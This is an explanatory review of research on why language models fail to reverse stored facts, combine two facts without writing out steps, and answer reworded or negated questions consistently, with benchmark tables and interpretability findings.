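The contrast suggests that the model has the rule but can't retrieve the fact. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the film's title and use the words on either side of it. When the fact is only in its weights, the model has no sentence to search and depends on whatever links training has built. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes a memory that retrieves the original text when a question needs it. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" could then answer "Who taught Aristotle?" by rereading the sentence.

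But a success with the fact in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used the rule when it failed without it. For stronger evidence, we need a test that separates the meaning of the relation from the order of the names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, built one by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. For some pairs, the text said only that A is the father of B. The models then faced two kinds of question:

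- "Who is the son of A?" requires the rule that links "father" and "son", but the names keep their order, from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same word as the training sentence, but the model has to get from B to A.

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly. They did far worse on the second kind, although it needs no new word. The same gap appeared for friendship, where the model has no second word to learn because "friend" is its own inverse. These models had learned what the relations imply but still could not go from the second name to the first.

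Zhu and colleagues used small models and sentences built from templates, and in their artificial families every father's child is a son. They did not test whether order also explains the failures of large pretrained models. But their result agrees with that of Lampinen and colleagues, who used a much larger model and a different method.

### Writing the reverse into the training data

The most direct remedy is to train models on each fact in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did this for people's jobs, with sentences such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and the gap between the two directions almost disappeared. The models had seen each fact in both orders, so this result doesn't show that they had learned to reverse facts. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, seeing some facts in both orders did not help models reverse the others.

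So in ordinary training text, every fact needs its own reversed sentence, and rare facts often don't have one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that even trillions of tokens do not solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They propose training on each text twice, once normally and once backwards with names kept intact. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise", which makes the network predict the son after the mother. Lampinen and colleagues instead had a model read the training sentences in its prompt and write rephrasings and reversals, which they added to the training data. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to about the level the model reached when it had the facts in its prompt.

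Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get the same effect without adding any reversed facts. They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on three kinds of question and answer. For Alice and Bob, these amounted to:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (This appeared six times.)
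2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

The second and third sentences are true by definition and contain no information about who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues call such sentences an identity bridge. They tested whether the model could then complete "The wife of Bob is". It scored about zero when trained only on the ordinary fact and about 50% when the bridge was added. The result was similar for parents and children.

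The bridge seems to work because the model learns the same name for "Alice's husband" and for "Bob". If it treats the two phrases alike, what it has learned about the wife of "Alice's husband" also applies to the wife of "Bob". Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then concluding that someone else who lives in Japan speaks Japanese too.

The method is fragile, however. When the second sentence was the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse. About 60% of the time, it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob, because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names, and many real full names are at least that long. Ma and colleagues also prove that the bridge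 works in a one-layer network, but their proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which gives it part of the rule from the start.

### Models that fill in blanks

Another approach is to change what the network is trained to predict. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained partly to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

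Masked diffusion models are trained to restore tokens hidden at random anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. To write an answer, they start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and three ordinary models that predict the next token, giving each fact in only one order. The table shows the percentage of right answers on T-REx, a collection of facts that link two things by a relation, and on reversed questions about celebrities and their parents.

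| Model | Type | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed | Parents, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 | 43.7 |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 87.3 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next token | 89.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next token | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the models had learned to name the parent when given the child, and had to name the child when given the parent. The celebrities are real, so a model may have been able to give some of the answers before fine-tuning, but this can hardly explain such a large difference between the two types.

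It may seem obvious that filling in blanks helps, since a model that has to restore "___'s child is Bob" practises getting from Bob to Alice. But Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain the result. The reverse question is "Bob's parent is ___", where the blank comes after Bob instead of before, and the model never practised that arrangement. In their one-layer analysis, the support that Bob gives to Alice as the missing word is a product of two numbers:

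support for Alice = attention to Bob × s(Bob→Alice)

Attention is how much the network draws on one token when it fills in another, and it depends on their positions. The stored number s(Bob→Alice) does not depend on position, so training with the blank before Bob also helps when the blank comes after Bob. How much it helps depends on how much attention Bob gets in that order.

Jeon and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only how small one-layer models represent position. On sequences of ten tokens, reversed accuracy was 11.5% when position affected the stored information, 43.1% with the method most current models use, and 99.8% with a method that keeps attention most alike in both directions. A one-layer next-token model scored 0%. This is good evidence for the explanation in small networks. In LLaDA and Dream, Jeon and colleagues found signs of the same process but could not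 show that it accounts for the whole result.

Diffusion models still have trouble with reversed relations, and the order of the names is only part of the problem. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on sentences such as "A's parent is B" and asked about them in four ways. It got 92% on "Who is A's parent?" and 47% on the reversed question "Who is B's child?". But it got only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the names in their original order, and 25% on "Whose parent is B?". Accuracy therefore fell further when the wording changed than when the direction was reversed in a familiar form. He and colleagues attribute 27% of the errors to the model restoring names piece by piece. Hiding whole names at once and adding some reversed examples raised accuracy only from 47% to 50% on "Who is B's child?" and from 25% to 26% on "Whose parent is B?".

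### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions may still not have structured knowledge. It could store one fact and use it in either direction, or store two separate entries that happen to agree. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which was the case in models that had overcome the reversal curse.

The researchers first removed parts of the training to see which ones the models needed to answer reversed questions. One dataset combined 1,000 invented things and 20 relations into 40,000 sentences covering both directions, with only 200 reversed sentences held back for the test. A model trained to predict the next token scored near zero on those 200, despite training on thousands of other reversed pairs. Models trained with two methods that hide words scored 99.5% and 100%, but both fell to 0% when the training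 never hid the thing that the reversed question asks for. The same happened with sentences about invented celebrities and with comparisons between nonsense words. The models could give a reversed answer only if they had been trained to predict that answer.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states, meaning the numbers inside each network just before it answered. A model's state for "A > B" was no closer to its state for "B < A" than to its state for an unrelated fact. It should have been closer if the model held the two statements as a single fact. The researchers also trained a simple formula to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. For a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, the formula could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact.

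This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The formula could detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The network's state could also differ because it is about to output B in one case and A in the other, even if both answers came from the same stored fact. Still, the result fits the analysis by Jeon and colleagues better than it may seem to, because s(A→B) and s(B→A) remain two separate numbers in their one-layer network. Filling in blanks trains both, whereas predicting the next word trains only one.

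If a model stores the two directions of a relation as separate entries, they can also contradict each other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes edits to a stored fact that change a model's answer in one direction but not the other. After such an edit, a model might name a new husband for Alice but still name Alice as her former husband's wife. A model that stored both directions as a single fact could not contradict itself in this way. The proposed solution is to edit the fact in both directions.

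### Architecture or training data

Researchers disagree about whether the curse is a limit of the architecture. The proof for the one-layer network seems to show that it is, at least for models that predict the next token. But Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that the standard architecture can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions. They gave each person or thing its own code instead of a name made of several tokens. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where a model gets 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

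This score is somewhat optimistic, because Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported the best result on the test questions from any point in training. But it is far from zero, so predicting the next item does not rule out reversal in principle. Wang and Sun argue that the problem starts with names. A network processes an input name in its early layers and prepares to output a name in its late layers, and it may never connect the two as the same person. Similar names also interfere with each other, because adjusting the weights for one person changes the representation of another. Ma and colleagues' result with names of different lengths fits this explanation well.

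The training data matters too, since seeing a fact in both orders removes the gap for that fact. But a model that has learned the rule shouldn't need to see every fact in both orders, just as a person doesn't. The 40,000-sentence experiment shows that a next-token model can be trained on thousands of examples of the rule and still not apply it to a new stored fact. More data can therefore hide the weakness without removing it. Most plausibly, standard training makes the two directions separate, and the data then determines which facts a model learns both ways.

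### Current models and human memory

The best test of recent models on facts they learned naturally comes from Calderon and colleagues, who asked about each of a set of Wikipedia facts in both directions. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig there. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

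The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. They compare this to a person having a name on the tip of their tongue, or being sure they would recognise an answer they can't produce.

The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation, though. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk, which is the direction it can already answer. A chain of thought may work the same way, with the model suggesting a few bands and checking where each one first played. So neither result shows that the model has a stored link from the club to the band.

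People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Psychologists have studied the effect with memorised sequences. Berglund and colleagues mention reciting the alphabet in reverse, but know of no case in which people fail as completely as the fine-tuned models did. Someone who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film might later forget the name, but would not usually find it as unfamiliar as a random one.

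Human memory is a much better comparison for GPT-5's 9-point gap than for a score of zero. But the two tests measure different things. Wikipedia facts often appear on many web pages and in both orders, so GPT-5 may have learned many of them in both directions. Qwen 3.5, a recent but small model, learned new T-REx facts perfectly in one direction and got none right in the other. This suggests that newer models do better on familiar facts mainly because they were trained on more text and can reason before they answer, and that a fact that appears in only one order can still be hard to reverse.

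## Combining two facts without writing out the steps

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A model needs both facts to answer the two-step question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The linking item is 86, which is the answer to the first step and the starting point for the second. It appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model has to find it.

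The second step is often a matter of definition or convention. Tesla's age at death is an arbitrary fact, but radon is by definition the element with atomic number 86, and 86 is even because of what "even" means. Such rules are of little use to a model that can't apply them to the arbitrary facts it has stored. Many models can do this if they first write "Tesla died at 86", but not if they have to answer immediately. Researchers use the term "latent reasoning" for combining facts inside the network without writing out an intermediate step.

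### Even months and lucky majors

Answering "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" also takes two steps, linked by the year 1942. Allen-Zhu and Li ran controlled tests with their 100,000 invented people, asking about birth months rather than years. They started with a small model that had trained on five differently worded biographies of each person and could give nearly everyone's birth date. They then trained it on questions such as whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month, and tested it on 50,000 people who had not appeared in those questions.

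For other questions, Allen-Zhu and Li invented a convention that gave each of 100 university majors a "luckiness" number, from 0 for Computer Science to 99 for Music. The model had to give the remainder after dividing the number for a person's major by 5, or decide whether one person's major was luckier than another's. In one version of the training, about half of the answers stated the month or major first, so the model practised answering both directly and in steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

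| Question | People in training questions | Guessing | Direct answer | Direct answer, after practice with both kinds | Month or major written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Is one person's birth month later? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Remainder of the major's number | 50,000 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
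| Is one person's major luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |

Someone who knew everyone's birth month would need only about twelve examples, one per month, to learn which months count as even. After training on questions about 10,000 people, the model still got only 76% right. With 50,000 people it reached 95%, so it could learn the task, but only very slowly.

The model learned almost nothing on the tasks about majors without the written step. In a larger experiment, accuracy at comparing majors stayed close to guessing even after 2.5 million training examples. One model got 34% of the remainders right when it answered directly, but 99% when it wrote the major first. It had stored people's majors and learned the invented numbers, but often failed to combine them when it answered directly.

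Some models could give a person's whole birth date but not the year alone. The biographies gave dates in the American order, as in "October 2, 1996", and Allen-Zhu and Li take the result to mean that the model has to produce the month and day before it can recall the year. Such a model would fail if asked to say immediately whether the person was born in an odd year, because it couldn't yet recall the year.

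Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 had the same trouble with real people. It gave the right birth date for 99% of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, but correctly judged whether the birth month was even only 50.7% of the time. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum, so its errors on birth months were not due to trouble with the rule for even numbers.

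The model did better when asked which of two people was born earlier. It was right for 81.6% of all pairs, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference. Another possible reason is that roughly knowing when people lived is enough to answer for most pairs, but not for two people born in the same decade. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed similar questions in October 2024, and Allen-Zhu and Li later confirmed the failures in Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7.

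### Removing the shortcuts

With real facts, a model can also get a two-step question right without using the linking item. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should identify the year as 1984, then recall that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer "United States" because many web pages mention Johansson and the country together, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

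Yang and colleagues built a set of 7,232 questions to avoid this. They kept a question only if its starting point and answer appeared together in none of 4.8 billion documents. They used these documents as a stand-in for training text, which most companies keep private. They also dropped a question for any model that still answered it correctly with the starting point removed. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts, and they excluded replies that wrote out the linking item.

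Answering directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4% of these questions right and GPT-4o 7.6%, the best results among 41 models. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got 92.8%. Its direct answers were right 84.5% of the time when the linking item was a country and 5.7% when it was a year.

The low overall scores mostly reflect questions linked by a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 questions are linked by a country, and most of them ask for its national anthem or official numeric code. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on these because training text often presents facts about a country together. Another reason may be that writing about a university mentions its country more often than writing about a person mentions their birth year.

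On a similar set of questions without these precautions, models scored about three times as high, so results from tests with looser controls should be treated with caution. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 2 billion weights knew nearly all the individual facts behind 20 two-step questions and answered between 11 and 14 of the questions correctly. But some of the questions use famous pairs such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris, which a model can connect without going through France. The wrong answers are more informative, because the models typically gave the linking item instead of the final answer. For example, one gave "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

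### Teaching a model both facts

Using made-up facts is a stricter way to rule out shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training covered 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, it also included the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could practise combining facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

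The four models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but none did better than chance when they had to answer directly.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked about the creator of her favourite language, which Llama could have learned in pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly when it wrote only the answer. It had learned only about 65% of the second facts, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs for which it had both facts. No web page mentions these fictional people, so the correct answers are good evidence of latent reasoning.

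Llama also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why the model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts it learned separately. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form that a model can't combine, the mixed pairs should fail too. The researchers warn that tests with invented facts can understate a model's ability, and tests with famous facts can overstate it.

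### Two and three steps in newer models

In January 2026, a new set of questions about real facts made it possible to compare stronger models. Many of the questions use a number, such as someone's age at death, to pick out something else. One asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. The last of these three steps is purely a matter of convention, because a state chooses its flower by law.

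The questions are designed to be hard to guess. Each type has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and the same is true of the linking items. The steps are largely unrelated, so few texts are likely to mention both Pushkin and the goldenrod. The set also avoids links that are too familiar to count as a step, such as "the 17th US president", which is practically another name for Andrew Johnson.

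Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Missing facts can't explain many of these errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single steps right and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. The Gemini scores are slightly less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so its replies had to be started for it, and any response that contained reasoning was counted as wrong.

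The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 also depend partly on filler text. After each question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300, which gave the network more tokens to process but no information. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in open models. Adding a row of dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% when it was asked for the last letter of an Indian state capital's name.

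Open models still often fail to combine two facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested them with reasoning switched off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts between 37% and 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time, although they had every fact stored. These scores may overstate this ability, because the study screened out shortcuts by checking links in the Wikidata database, not by searching training text as Yang and colleagues did.

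The same models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models' to chance.

Small models without further training can fail at two-step reasoning even when the prompt contains the facts. In a later part of the series by Allen-Zhu and Li, Allen-Zhu gave new models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The best models, with 8 billion weights, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

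GPT-6 Astra seems to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at combining two facts without writing out the steps. In a small comparison, both models received 24 prompts and could use no reasoning tokens. One prompt was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra got it right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none.

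Another question started from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Astra was always right when the question named the city. It was right 70% of the time when it had to work out the city from its position on the Danube, and 20% when it also had to work out the river from Einstein's birthplace. These scores come from a few hand-written prompts without the January set's controls for guessing, so they are not comparable with the scores on that set.

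According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra succeeds without written reasoning at about half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, and chains of facts are harder for Astra than it suggests. A person who knew all the facts could probably answer the question about Einstein's birthplace in a minute or two.

### Looking up the second fact too late

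The main explanation for these failures is that the network passes each token through its layers only once, from first to last. For the question about Tesla, it has to retrieve 86 before it can retrieve radon. Suppose it retrieves 86 in layer 20, but the fact that element 86 is radon is stored in layer 10. It can't use that fact because layer 10 has already run.

An interpretability experiment by Biran and colleagues, summarised by Brauer and colleagues, supports this account. They found the linking item in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. They then copied the network's internal numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one, which let the model try the second lookup again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. It is strong evidence that timing matters, because the change added no facts to the model.

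Yang and colleagues looked for the linking item inside a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. They copied the model's internal numbers at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then output "1984". The model output the linking item more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which matches the higher scores on questions linked by a country.

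A model can also reach a right answer by more than one route. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a two-step process alongside shortcuts.

But layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the second fact would come after the first about half the time, so models should get at least half of the two-step questions right. Their models did no better than chance. They also trained Llama to store the first facts in roughly its first 12 layers and the second facts in the next 12, and it still failed. Training the network to represent the linking item partway through did not help either, because the effect did not carry over to new questions.

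They suggest that the linking item may be in the wrong form. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. If the network represents the two differently, the "Hay" it finds in the first step is not in the form required for the second. Wang and Sun made a similar argument about reversed facts.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) cites research that traces failures to upper layers, which output the linking item instead of using it to find the next fact. This would explain why a model might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models generalised reliably when the second step resembled those in their training, and failed when it did not. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models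 work through the steps in layer order at all.

Adding filler tokens (dots and numbers) after the question nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-step questions, which also suggests that layer order is not the only limit. A layer can use only what lower layers have produced, whether for the current token or earlier ones, so filler tokens don't let the network return to a lower layer.

Brauer and colleagues examined what happens during filler by having models add two stored facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). They could detect both numbers inside DeepSeek V3 whether or not it got the sum right, but they could detect the total afterward only when it did. When it got the sum wrong, the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them. It had not run out of layers between one lookup and the next, because neither lookup depends on the other.

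*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes a looped network, which runs the same layers more than once, as one remedy. If the first pass reaches a fact too early to use it, the fact is available again on the second pass. Another reason the paper gives is that looping would make the linking item's form more similar across layers.

Looping does not always work, though. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* describes earlier looped models that answered new two-step questions after being trained on about 7 or 13 two-step examples per single fact. The paper's own looped model was trained on only 2 or 4 per fact and did not generalise.

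Astra may use such a design. The Chinese-language article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from 华尔街见闻, cites a report in The Information that it does. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka treats the details of the architecture as rumours. Looping could help explain Astra's results, but showing this would require comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

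### What written reasoning repairs

Once a model has written "Tesla died at 86", the network reads the number as ordinary input, starting from the first layer, and can use every layer to look up element 86. Writing out the steps solves both the timing problem and the form problem, which is probably why it raised GPT-4o's score on Yang and colleagues' questions from 7.6% to 92.8%. With written steps, it also mattered much less whether the linking item was a country or a year.

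Writing out the steps does not correct a wrong first fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's test of even and odd months, a model that wrote the wrong month could still be right by luck half the time. If it recalls the month correctly for a share h of people, and then always classifies the month correctly, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = h + (1 − h) × 0.5

With h = 0.91 this gives 95.5%, close to the measured 94.2%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from recalling the wrong month rather than from misclassifying the month.

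Errors become more likely when a question needs more facts. In another task, the model had to find the difference between two people's birth months, and it recalled each month correctly 78.1% of the time. The chance of getting both right is 0.781 × 0.781, or about 61%, and the measured accuracy was 61.5%. Reasoning also can't supply a linking item that the model can't recall, for instance because it learned the relation only in the other direction.

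Training a model on written steps does little to improve its answers when it doesn't write the steps out. On the remainders of majors' numbers, this training raised the accuracy of direct answers only from 31.6% to 34.2%. The steps also have to come before the answer. Claude initially denied that 2027 was next year without writing out the steps first.

Writing out the steps does not correct a wrong default interpretation. Asked whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, a model that takes the name to mean the president's father will still say yes. But if it writes "1915" first, the reader can see where the answer went wrong.

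## The same fact reworded or translated

Anyone who knows that Good Friday is a Friday can answer the question however it is worded. "Not false" means "true" because of what "not" means, and by convention "London" and "Londres" name the same city. So even when a fact is arbitrary, such as where a singer was born, a definition or convention lets you work out the answer to one version of the question from the answer to another. A model with structured knowledge should get all the versions right or all of them wrong.

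### Accuracy and consistency

The correct answer to each of these four questions is "yes":

1. Does Good Friday always fall on a Friday?
2. Is it false that Good Friday sometimes falls on another day?
3. If a day is not a Friday, can we be sure that it is not Good Friday?
4. Is Friday the day on which Good Friday always falls?

A model that answers "no" to the second question and "yes" to the others has an accuracy of 75%, but its second answer contradicts the other three, so the set fails. A model that answers "no" to all four is consistent but has an accuracy of zero.

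Accuracy alone can't show how often a model's answers contradict each other. Over 100 sets like this one, a model with 75% accuracy might get 75 sets completely right and 25 completely wrong, with no contradictions. Or it might miss one question in every set, and then every set would contain a contradiction.

Many researchers count a set of answers as consistent only if every answer is right. This is stricter than requiring the answers to be compatible, because a model that is wrong in the same way every time also fails.

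### Logical and surface rewrites

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used this stricter measure on 350 families of five questions. In one family, the original question gives the rule that rain always means wet ground, adds that rain is falling, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other four questions change it as follows:

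- The contrapositive reverses the rule and negates both halves: "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- The double negation asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- The negation flip asks, "Is the ground not wet?", so the right answer becomes "no".
- The passive voice asks, "Is the ground made wet?", which is meant to change only the surface wording.

Some families use other rewrites, such as swapping "all" and "some" using "not". The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The last four columns of the table give the consistency score for each kind of rewrite. All figures are percentages.

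| Model | Original question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
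| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

A model with a 98.9% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all five right 94.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both score well below that, so the rewrites must be harder for them than the original questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model that always reasons before it answers, does much better than either.

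Logical rewrites are harder for GPT-5.4-mini because they change the steps that lead to the answer. With the passive question, the model can still infer directly from the rain that the ground is wet. The contrapositive version gives the rule as "if the ground is dry, it is not raining", so the model has to infer that the ground is not dry because it is raining, and is therefore wet.

To handle double negation, a model has to cancel the two negatives. A model that treats "not" as a cue for "no" will get a single negation right and a double one wrong. That would explain why GPT-5.4-mini scored ten percentage points higher on the negation flip than on double negation. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble with 50 families built on stacked negatives. It got all five questions right in only half of these families without reasoning, but in 94% with it.

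The difference between logical and surface rewrites does not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about as much trouble with the passive voice as with the contrapositive. Some of the passive questions may also change the meaning, since "made wet" suggests that something caused the wetness.

GPT-5.4's overall score stayed the same with high reasoning because its score on the 50 families about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in these families, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. They call this overcautious, but the answers may also reflect a convention of logic. Traditional logic lets us conclude from "all unicorns have horns" that some unicorns have horns, but modern logic does not, because there may be no unicorns. If some of the questions depended on this inference, GPT-5.4 may have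 reasoned correctly under the modern convention.

### Golden retrievers, dogs and mammals

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, looked for contradictions without asking any questions. They took 12 models with up to 14 billion weights, fresh from pretraining, and measured how plausible each model found a word after a fragment such as "A golden retriever is a". They then checked whether these plausibilities fitted a logical rule:

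- Negation: "dog" should be plausible after "A golden retriever is a" or after "A golden retriever is not a", but not after both.
- Mutual exclusion: a golden retriever can be a mammal or a reptile, but not both, and Paris can't be in both France and Germany.
- Transitivity: if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal.

If a model gives two completions the plausibilities p and q, the probability that exactly one of them holds is:

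p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

Suppose "dog" has a plausibility of 0.9 after "is a" and 0.7 after "is not a". The model's score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. It fails because this is below the 0.5 it would have scored by giving both completions a plausibility of 0.5.

No model passed more than 23.1% of the negation tests. On the mutual exclusion tests, pass rates were 9% to 32% for places and 49% to 68% for the rest. Larger models often did worse on transitivity. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed 81% of the transitivity tests, and the largest passed 40%.

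These results are weaker evidence of contradiction than they seem. "A golden retriever is not a dog" could be the start of "not a dog for a small flat", so rating "dog" as plausible there doesn't amount to denying that golden retrievers are dogs. A model fails the transitivity rule only when it rates both premises as plausible and the conclusion as implausible, so a model that rates all three as implausible passes. A larger model may score lower because it has learned that people usually call a golden retriever a dog and seldom a mammal. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

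### One person under several names

Jack Back is a pseudonym of the DJ David Guetta, so a question about the occupation of either has the same answer. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such names alike. Wikipedia gives each article an official title and redirects readers who enter another name. The researchers used these redirects to build RedirectQA, which has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairings of a fact with an alternative name. They asked 13 models the same questions with the official name and with the alternative.

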